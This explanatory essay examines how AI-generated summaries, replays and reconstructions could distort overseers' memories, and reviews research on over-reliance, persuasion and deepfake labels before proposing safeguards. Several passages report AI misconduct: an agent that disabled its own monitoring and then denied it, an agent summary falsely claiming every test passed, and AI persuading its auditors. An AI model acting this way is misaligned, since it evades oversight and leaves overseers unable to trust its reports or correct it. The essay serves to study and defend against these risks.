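An overseer reviewing a past decision can recognise over-reliance on AI only by remembering which parts the AI contributed. *The AI Memory Gap*, the experiment in which 184 people misremembered which work they had done with AI, shows that such memories can be unreliable.

Participants came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, half of them with a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. A week later they read their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. They said which ones they had worked on, and whether the idea and the sentence were each their own or made with AI. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers about the source.

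| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 37.7% reflects a consistent error. People who had written a sentence themselves tended to think the idea behind it was theirs too. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It averaged about 80 out of 100 whenever AI had taken part, and for AI ideas that people had written up themselves, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

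People also claimed work they had never done. They said they had worked on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had tackled and 18% of the unseen sentences about unfamiliar problems. Some of these answers were probably guesses.

The experiment involved no oversight, and it was harder than most office work because participants switched between working alone and with AI dozens of times in one session. But reviewers often work in the way that caused the most errors, with software pointing something out and a person writing it up. If an investigator later asks whether the reviewer or the software spotted the problem, the reviewer could sincerely give the wrong answer.

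### The argument step by step

The argument that AI-made accounts could damage oversight by distorting memory has five steps:

1. Some oversight decisions rest on recollection.
2. The overseer, or a witness the overseer depends on, meets an AI-made account of the same events.
3. Some of these accounts are wrong, by error or by design.
4. The errors enter people's memories of the events.
5. No record corrects the decision.

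The use of interviews and testimony is good evidence that some decisions rest on memory. AI agents leave fuller records than human employees do, so an organisation may be able to judge an agent's conduct from its logs alone. Logs are less useful for judging the human side of an incident, such as whether the engineer on duty saw a warning and took it seriously.

Overseers do read AI-made accounts. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. One described giving an agent a task, doing something else, and coming back only to look at the result. But someone who never watched the agent has no memory of its work to distort, so a wrong report can give them only a false belief. The argument that AI accounts distort overseers' memories applies only to people who experienced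 the events and later encountered an account of them, such as an operator who watched a live feed or an employee whose meeting an AI tool summarised. So far there is little sign that overseers encounter such accounts as immersive scenes.

There is good evidence that AI-made accounts can be wrong. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes how an author checked a gift book of 366 daily entries about her life that a chatbot had expanded in the first person. The chatbot's documented inputs were just a template and a quotation for each day, and it produced scenes that the record of her life did not support. She caught the problem before publication.

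An agent's account of its own work can be wrong in ways that matter more for oversight. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reports that researchers deliberately introduced 24 omissions into coding agents' work, and the agents' own reports revealed 19 of them. It adds that this method depends on the agent being honest. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent removed a monitoring component and then falsely denied it to the user. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so the case does not show that any person or system set out to distort an overseer's memory.

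The evidence that such errors enter memory comes from the experiments on witnesses, including the one in which a misleading AI summary changed which road sign people reported. Those participants watched short clips in which they had no stake, and a professional who pays closer attention should notice more conflicts. But training did not protect the military personnel who misremembered their interrogation. Professionals also attend to what seems important at the time, and an incident can later make other details important.

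The last step, that no record corrects the decision, is the easiest to dispute because logs and recordings are easy to make. But a record helps only if it is complete and someone checks it. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had the full code and the written requirements in front of them and still missed most of the hidden defects. More material may not help either. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* tested six AI models as reviewers of coding agents, and none of them did best with the complete log of the agent's steps. Whether people would do better is unknown. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned experiment on this, which will give human reviewers the changed code alone, the raw log of the agent's steps, or selected evidence from the log, and count how often they approve incorrect changes.

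Records can also be AI-generated. If an organisation keeps only an AI summary of a meeting and that summary contains a mistake, anyone who misremembers the meeting in the same way will find their memory confirmed when they check the minutes.

### A replay, a summary and a reconstruction

Suppose a remote operator is watching several delivery robots when one of them hits a parked bicycle. That evening, the operator watches a replay that an AI model generated from the robot's sensor data, filling in whatever the cameras missed. The replay shows a child's scooter rolling into the robot's path just before the collision, although no scooter was there. A month later, a safety manager asks whether the operator could have stopped the robot in time.

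The operator saw the event and then a false version of it, as in the misinformation experiments. The experiment with altered replays of people's sports performance makes some change in memory plausible. The robot's original video, if the company kept it, could show that there was no scooter, but not where the operator was looking or when they realised something was wrong. The replay may have changed the operator's memory of those details. In this case a false memory could affect the finding, but probably only the part about the operator's own conduct.

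An evaluator might give an agent's work a high score because the agent wrongly claimed in its summary that every test passed. This mistake comes from trusting the summary, not from a distorted memory, because the evaluator never saw the tests run. The evaluator can also still inspect the work.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking factual claims, suggests how an agent's summary of its own work can mislead an evaluator. When the AI assistant was unsure about a claim, seeing its verdict helped people if the verdict was right and hurt them if it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence the assistant had collected helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An evaluator who reads an agent's verdict on itself before looking at the work therefore takes a greater risk, whether or not the verdict affects their memory.

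If an auditor asked the evaluator six months later why they passed the agent, the evaluator might falsely remember checking test results that they had only read about in the summary. *The AI Memory Gap* makes this plausible, since its participants claimed AI ideas as their own and recognised work that they had never done.

The third case fits the argument best. An investigator is looking into an accident at a plant where an AI system controlled the valves. Before the interviews, the company invites the staff to put on headsets and walk through a generated reconstruction to refresh their memories. The reconstruction shows a warning light on, but it was actually off. Nobody logged whether the light was on, so the investigator has to ask the staff.

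The staff experienced the accident, then encountered a wrong account of it, and now supply the only evidence. They are likely to make the same mistake, and the investigator may take their agreement as corroboration. But agreement is weaker evidence when witnesses share a source of error. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness independently had a 10% chance of misremembering the light without the reconstruction and a 40% chance with it. Two witnesses would both be wrong 1% of the time without it and 16% of the time with it.

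Even here, the evidence is indirect, and we don't know whether the headset would affect memory more than a written report would. Any statements the investigator took before the walk-through would show what people remembered at that point.

### Judging badly without misremembering

Overseers can make the same bad decisions with their memories intact. They may trust a wrong output, or an AI may talk them into a wrong conclusion.

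Researchers have studied over-reliance for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found one of the largest effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

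Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgment in about 7% of cases. The advice influenced final estimates almost as much as the experts' first estimates did, and it had more influence under time pressure. Overall, though, the AI improved their performance. The mammography figures look far worse partly because they cover only cases with wrong suggestions, which that study's researchers had made unusually common.

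People are also poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Judging by how often participants overrode it, they followed about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its incorrect advice. Richer interfaces changed how often they followed the AI but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgment. Paying them for accuracy helped only somewhat.

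The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to the oversight of AI agents. Each of 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. The instructions had warned everyone that code could pass those checks and still be wrong. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they missed it, 79% rated their confidence at four or five out of five. More skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did not.

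A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a task with an obvious failure came immediately before one with a hidden defect, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for differences in task difficulty. Many of these overseers therefore misjudged code that was in front of them, and their errors did not come from memory.

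The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Professionals who answer for their decisions may therefore be less prone to it than paid volunteers.

Persuasion changes what people conclude, even if they remember the facts correctly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader. Elite debaters moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage disappeared, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying more information. They warn that misaligned AI systems could influence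 the people who audit them, but no auditors took part in their experiments.

Persuasion is much weaker when an AI has to slip it into ordinary conversation. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it.

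That obstacle may protect an overseer less than it protects an ordinary user, because someone who questions an AI system about its own conduct has already raised the subject on which it might mislead them. But an auditor has evidence to check and a reason to be suspicious, which participants in a survey about economic policy mostly lack. Neither study of persuasion measured what people remembered.

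Of the three routes to a bad decision, over-reliance has by far the strongest evidence, because researchers have observed it in experts working in their own field and in people overseeing coding agents. There is strong evidence that persuasion can change political opinions, but no evidence on whether it affects auditors. There is also strong evidence that witnesses of films and staged events can form false memories, but nobody has shown that a false memory from an AI-made account changed an overseer's decision.

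Fewer things also have to go wrong for over-reliance to cause a bad decision than for a false memory to cause one. Suppose AI-made accounts inform 500 of an organisation's 1,000 oversight decisions a year, and 50 of those accounts are wrong on a point that matters. If overseers accept 60% of the wrong accounts, over-reliance leads to 30 bad decisions. A false memory can cause a bad decision only if the decision also rests on recollection, which might be true of ten of the 50. The error must then enter the person's memory, perhaps in three of those ten, and no record may correct it, perhaps in one or two of the three. These proportions are guesses, and a much larger share of decisions would rest on recollection in an accident inquiry that depends on witnesses.

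A false memory may also be harder to correct, as the study with spliced recordings suggests. An overseer who trusted a wrong summary can discard it when a colleague points out the mistake. But a witness whose memory includes the error may repeat it in good faith to the next investigator, who has no reason to suspect that it came from an AI-generated account.

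## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Witnesses cannot reliably spot errors in their own memories, so safeguards have to prevent the errors, help people work out where a detail came from, or preserve an outside record to check memories against. Psychologists have tested several safeguards on people who watched filmed crimes. Other researchers have tested labels and corrections on deepfakes and AI-written articles, but they mostly measured what people concluded from the material, not what they remembered. None of the experiments below presented the false information in an immersive scene.

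### Writing an account first

People who record what they saw before encountering any other version have an account that stays the same even if their memory later changes. Recalling the event so soon might also strengthen the memory and make false details easier to notice, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

Much of the research uses the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses can complete at the scene without a police officer. It has them think back to where they were and how they felt, report everything in order without guessing, describe any offenders and sketch the scene. It ends with questions about other witnesses, vehicles and the viewing conditions.

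In *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) showed people a simulated crime and had half of them complete a self-administered interview about it straight afterwards. After a delay, everyone encountered false details, in a news report in one study and in leading questions in the other. In both studies, those who had completed the interview forgot less and resisted the false details better.

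Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, found no such protection. Their 141 students watched two men trick their way into an elderly couple's home. Some then completed the interview, some wrote a free account and some did neither. One to two weeks later, all read a news article that changed eight details, such as replacing a silver Peugeot with a silver Ford Focus. On a multiple-choice test, students chose the article's false version 29.7% of the time after the interview, 28.4% after a free account and 28.5% after neither. The groups were small enough that the interview could still have cut these errors by seven or eight percentage points, but probably not more.

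The two results may differ partly because the studies used different tests. Several earlier studies of the interview asked open questions, and a person can absorb a false detail without mentioning it in an open answer. A multiple-choice question that offers the false detail is more likely to reveal the false memory.

Even in the study by Bird and colleagues, students who had given an early account made fewer mistakes of other kinds on the later test. The interview also produced a fuller record, with about 18 correct details about the people involved, compared with seven in the free accounts. It produced more errors too, but fewer than one per person on average.

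Early questioning can also backfire. Thomas and colleagues showed students an episode of the TV series *24* and asked some of them 33 specific questions about it. Everyone then read a synopsis containing 11 false details. On a test immediately afterwards, the students who had answered the early questions reported 34% of the false details, and the others reported 23%. This is probably because the questions taught students which details mattered, so they paid more attention to those details in the synopsis and learned the false versions better.

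When Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 48-hour gap before the final test, early questioning no longer increased these errors, and it raised overall accuracy from 46% to 60%. But in an earlier experiment by Chan and Langley, early questioning still made people more suggestible a week later, so a delay does not always prevent this effect.

The form of the false account also matters. LaPaglia and Chan (2019), in *Telling a good story*, showed people a video of a bank robbery, questioned some of them and then gave everyone false details. Early questioning made people more suggestible when the details came with the surrounding story, but not when most of the story was removed or its order was shuffled. A generated replay is a coherent story with a lot of context, so it may be the kind of account that makes early questioning risky, though this is an inference because LaPaglia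 and Chan presented the false details only as text.

Overseers can reduce the risk by writing an open account instead of answering a list of questions, since neither type of early account made people more suggestible in the experiment by Bird and colleagues. They can also combine the account with a warning. In 2010, Thomas and two colleagues found that warning people about the later version, and telling them to keep it separate from the event, removed the extra suggestibility that followed an early test. People who had taken the test then remembered the event better than those who had not.

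People can speak their account instead of typing it. Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, found that people completed a spoken version of the interview faster than a typed one and reported about as much correct information.

### Warning people beforehand

A pre-warning tells people that the material they are about to see may contain errors. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) showed people 22 minutes of a silent film about a jewellery robbery and later played them a narration with some false details. Before the narration, they told one group that nobody had been able to check it and that answers should rely only on the film. On the final test, this group chose the false detail 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the unwarned group. The two groups had only 43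 people in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Warnings may help by making people read the later version more closely and notice where it conflicts with the event, which would help them remember which source said what. In a 1982 experiment by Greene and colleagues, warned people spent longer reading the misleading text. Warnings may instead help by making people take the unreliable version less seriously and remember less of it, but an overseer who has to use an AI summary for work can't just pay it less attention.

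Warnings also seem to affect how people search their memory. In an earlier study, Karanian and colleagues scanned people's brains during the final test. Those who had been warned, before or after the narration, showed more activity in visual areas and less in auditory areas, as one would expect if they were drawing more on the silent film and less on the spoken narration.

The protection from a warning may not last. In 2024, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues reported two experiments, with 337 people in total, on information that the researchers later retracted. A warning given beforehand made people rely less on the false information in their reasoning, but their reliance on it increased over the next seven days, even though they still remembered the retraction. The experiments tested reasoning, not memory of a witnessed event, but they suggest that a warning on an overseer's first day at work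 would do little a month later.

The benefits of training people to recognise misleading material can fade even faster. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (2024) found that 48 hours after a training video, people were better than an untrained group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones only if they had practised on a test straight after the video. An organisation that trains overseers should therefore have them practise on misleading summaries, and should repeat the warning whenever a summary or replay opens.

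### Labelling the material

A label works only if people discount what they know to be false, and they often discount it only partly. This tendency to keep using information in judgments after learning that it is false is called the continued influence effect. It can happen without a false memory, since someone can correctly remember that a video was fake and still let it affect their conclusion.

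Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings on two deepfake confessions. One showed a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, and the other showed a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Some participants saw a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". For the bribery video, others saw only a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

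| Warning before the deepfake | Official taking a bribe | Vegan eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Generic | 62.5% | – |
| Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |

When background noise hid the incriminating words in the bribery video, only 10.4% judged the official guilty because of the video. Compared with that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Even among warned people who accepted that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% across the three experiments still relied on it to find the person guilty.

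A labelled deepfake may influence a real investigation less than it influenced the study's participants. The official did not exist, so some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film, whose confession counts as evidence within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's framing might explain part of the result.

Their experiments also show that a wrong label can make people doubt a real video. When a real video of the confession carried the specific warning, the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The generic warning also reduced belief in his guilt when the video was real, and it did not help people recognise the fake. An AI company could therefore cast doubt on genuine footage of an accident by calling it AI-generated.

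*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness naming a local politician as the driver. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but those warned still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video. Introducing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions also weakened the accusation. Even with both the warning and this introduction, the deepfake kept about half of its influence.

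Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of the event. People learn that the accusation is false but not who was driving, so they keep using the only answer they have. If this is right, a label on a faulty AI replay will work better when the overseer can also see what really happened, for example in the original video.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues found that a misleading article affected people's reasoning about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a person. Warning people that AI systems make errors did not eliminate the article's influence by itself, but it did when combined with a later correction of the article's content. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore a poor substitute for correcting specific errors.

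All these experiments measured judgments rather than memory. The closest evidence on labels and memory is that readers of AI summaries accepted a wrong road sign as often when they knew an AI had written the summary as when they didn't.

Some cameras and editing programs attach provenance data, a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. An investigator can use this record to tell an original recording from a generated one. Uploading the file or taking a screenshot of it can remove the record, so its absence proves little. The record also can't help a witness who recalls a scene a month later and has only a memory to examine.

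**Visible marks.** A visible mark on the virtual object itself might help people remember later that it was virtual. Petiot and colleagues have collected examples from 151 works of fiction, where virtual objects may glow, look translucent, or appear in a single colour or as wire outlines. Their planned experiment would show people videos of 30 everyday objects, some with such effects, without telling them that their memory would be tested. Ten days later, participants would say which objects had been real and which virtual. The researchers would first make the effects equally noticeable, so that one would not work better than another just because it was stronger.

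The protocol can show which marks people remember, but it uses videos as a simplified substitute for augmented reality glasses. Marks may also be hard to keep in use, because people often want virtual scenery to look real and Petiot and colleagues imagine users being able to turn the marks off. An organisation that uses reconstructions in investigations could leave the marks on permanently. Tinting every invented part of a scene would also show viewers which details were not based on a recording, which a single "AI-generated" caption would not.

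### Warnings and corrections afterwards

Overseers will often learn that an account was wrong only after reading it. According to Loftus and colleagues, in 2014 Blank and Launay pooled experiments on warnings given after exposure to misinformation and found that these reduced the misinformation effect by nearly half. If the average effect in the fifty-year analysis were halved, the typical misled person would score below about 64% of controls instead of about three-quarters. The pooled results varied widely, from no reduction in some studies to complete removal of the effect in others.

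A post-warning cannot stop people from learning the false detail, so it must change how they use what they remember. It can prompt them to ask whether a detail came from the event or from the later account. It can also make clear that they should not use the account in their answers, which people who trust it may reasonably think they should do. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better reporting rather than more accurate memory.

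According to research that Loftus and colleagues review, warnings that identify the specific false detail work much better than general ones. Repeated misinformation is harder to counter. In one study, a warning given immediately after the misinformation helped people who had encountered it once but not those who had encountered it more than once. A later study found that both general and item-specific warnings could help even when the misinformation was repeated. Someone who has replayed a faulty reconstruction many times should still receive a correction that names the error.

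Overseers face another complication because many of the events they remember are alike. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 309 people watched videos of four similar surveillance missions, then watched another person's account of the first mission, which included some false details. A general warning given after the account reduced errors when participants had to recognise the right detail, but not when they had to recall it. Participants also found it harder to reject a false detail that came from one of the other three missions than a completely new one.

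An AI summary of a weekly safety review could easily contain the same kind of error, by attributing last month's decision to this month's meeting. A participant might then remember the decision correctly but assign it to the wrong meeting. A general warning about AI errors would probably give little protection, and a dated record of each meeting would give more.

Warnings can also make people reject some correct details because those details were also in the discredited account. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect. Item-specific corrections avoid much of it by identifying which part was wrong.

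Oeberst and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could undo false memories of whole events. In repeated interviews, they suggested both real and invented childhood events to students whose parents had helped prepare the stories. By the third interview, students had formed memories of 27% of the false events under mild suggestion and 56% under strong suggestion. The researchers then explained that a memory can come from family stories or photographs, and a new interviewer told the students that repeated questioning can create false memories.

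After these explanations, the rates fell to about 15% and 25%, close to their levels in the first interview. The explanations affected memories of real events much less. A year later, after the students had learned which events were invented, the rate was 5%. The interviewers did not need to know which memories were false, which is encouraging because investigators seldom know. However, the students had formed their false memories recently, in an experiment, and had no reason to defend them.

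**Corrections of AI-made material.** Evidence is mixed on whether corrections remove false memories. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade deepfakes could give people false memories of invented political scandals, though they were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception and detected no lasting change in beliefs or memories. *Debriefing works*, a 2023 study of fake news stories, also reports that participants could be corrected.

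By contrast, people who learned that recordings of their own actions were fake stopped believing they had performed the actions but kept some recollection of them. This may be because people remember a political scandal mostly as something they heard about, so little remains once they stop believing it. People who have watched themselves perform an action have a mental picture of it, which the correction does not erase. Generated scenes that include the viewer are more like these recordings than like news of a scandal.

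Correcting the facts may also leave reputations damaged. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the reputations of politicians shown in deepfakes. An operator blamed in a faulty replay could likewise have a damaged reputation among colleagues who know the replay was wrong.

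### A procedure for overseers

The results above suggest what a procedure for overseers should contain, but no experiment has tested a complete one. One overseer who might need such a procedure is the remote operator whose delivery robot hit a parked bicycle, and who later watched a generated replay containing a scooter that was never there.

1. *The company keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.* In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate every code, so the company also needs to store copies where the AI system cannot write. This step rests on how such logs work, not on memory experiments. It matters because an AI agent has already disabled part of its own monitoring and denied doing so.

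2. *The operator records an account before opening any AI summary or replay.* A few minutes of speech would be enough. The operator should describe what they saw, what they were looking at, when they realised something was wrong and what they are unsure of, since the robot's video will show little of this. Researchers have tested early accounts on witnesses to filmed crimes. The value of the record is clear, while the protection of the memory itself is uncertain.

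3. *The software shows a warning each time someone opens a generated account.* The warning should say that nobody has checked the material and that it may not match what the operator saw. Pre-warnings of this kind have worked with spoken and written accounts. Repeating them at every viewing is an inference from how quickly they fade.

4. *Someone checks the operator's account and the AI version against the raw record.* They should list each disagreement, such as the scooter, because item-specific corrections work better than general ones. They should leave the original account unchanged and add notes, so that a later reader can see what the operator believed at the time. Researchers have tested the correction, but not this way of producing it.

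5. *The investigator interviews witnesses separately, before anyone sees a reconstruction.* Experiments have repeatedly shown that witnesses who talk to each other can come to report the same errors. Keeping them from a shared replay extends this result to AI-made material. It may matter even more, since some research has found misinformation in written reports more convincing than misinformation heard in a conversation.

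6. *If a witness has already seen the replay, the investigator asks where each important detail came from.* The investigator can allow answers such as "I saw it", "it was in the replay", "both" and "I don't know". Asking about sources usually reduces the misinformation effect, and explaining how false memories arise helped in the study by Oeberst and colleagues. Nobody in those experiments had watched an AI-generated replay.

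Recording the account before the replay matters more than the equipment, because an account recorded afterward may already include the scooter. The procedure would be too slow for the hundreds of routine approvals an overseer may give in a day. A complete log is more practical for those, and the company can reserve the personal account for accidents, near misses and decisions to override or stop a system.

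When the raw record doesn't cover the disputed point, such as the operator's attention, the early account will usually be the best evidence available, although it can contain honest mistakes from the start.

### What the law requires

European law relies heavily on labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This duty applies from August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial. A realistic reconstruction of an accident at a real plant could fall under this disclosure rule.

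Much of what overseers read falls outside the rules on disclosing AI-generated content. The duty to tell readers that an AI wrote a text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover an internal summary of a safety meeting. The rule on disclosing deepfakes also exempts uses that the law authorises for investigating crimes. Even where the rules apply, the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that disclosure removes only part of a deepfake's influence.

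The AI Act has also banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that altered a reconstruction so that witnesses would clear an unsafe system might break this rule. An accidental error in a summary would be much harder to bring under the ban, and a false memory that changed no decision would fall outside it.

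The Act's logging rules are closer to what memory research supports. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Like the human oversight duties in Article 14, these rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. If an inquiry begins a year after an accident, the logs may already have been deleted.

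Utah and California have passed rules on police reports that software drafts from body-camera recordings. Since 2025, Utah has required officers to disclose the use of generative AI in a report and certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires the report to disclose which AI program was used and carry an officer's signature confirming the review. Police departments there must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it worked from.

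Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer compare the AI's version with the officer's final one and with the footage. But officers in both states may read the AI's draft before writing anything themselves. When they sign the report, they confirm that it matches their memory, which the draft may already have changed. Requiring officers to record a short account first would address this with little extra work.

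### How the safeguards compare

The ratings below are judgments about how well the evidence supports each safeguard against false memories. A low rating can mean that nobody has tested the safeguard, and some low-rated safeguards are still worth using for other reasons.

| Safeguard | What the evidence shows | Tested with AI-made content? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that names the false detail | Works better than a general warning | Partly: explaining that deepfakes were fake left no measurable lasting effect | Strong for details, less certain for scenes showing oneself |
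| General post-warning | Cuts the misinformation effect by nearly half on average, but can cast doubt on true details | Not for memory | Strong, with variable results |
| Pre-warning | Fewer errors on an immediate test; protection can fade within a week | Only for judgments about deepfakes | Moderate |
| Keeping witnesses apart | Witnesses who talk can adopt each other's errors | No | Moderate |
| Own account recorded first | Preserves an independent record; conflicting results on protecting memory | No | Strong as a record, weak as protection for memory |
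| Explaining how false memories arise | Reversed most of the increase in implanted childhood memories | No | Promising, from one study |
| "AI-generated" label | Removes about half of a deepfake's influence on judgments; did not protect readers of summaries | Yes | Weak |
| Visible marks on virtual objects | An experiment is planned | No | Plausible but unproven |
| Provenance data | Helps investigators identify a file's origin | Not for memory | Inferred |
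| Tamper-evident logs | Give investigators something to check memories against | Not for memory | Inferred |
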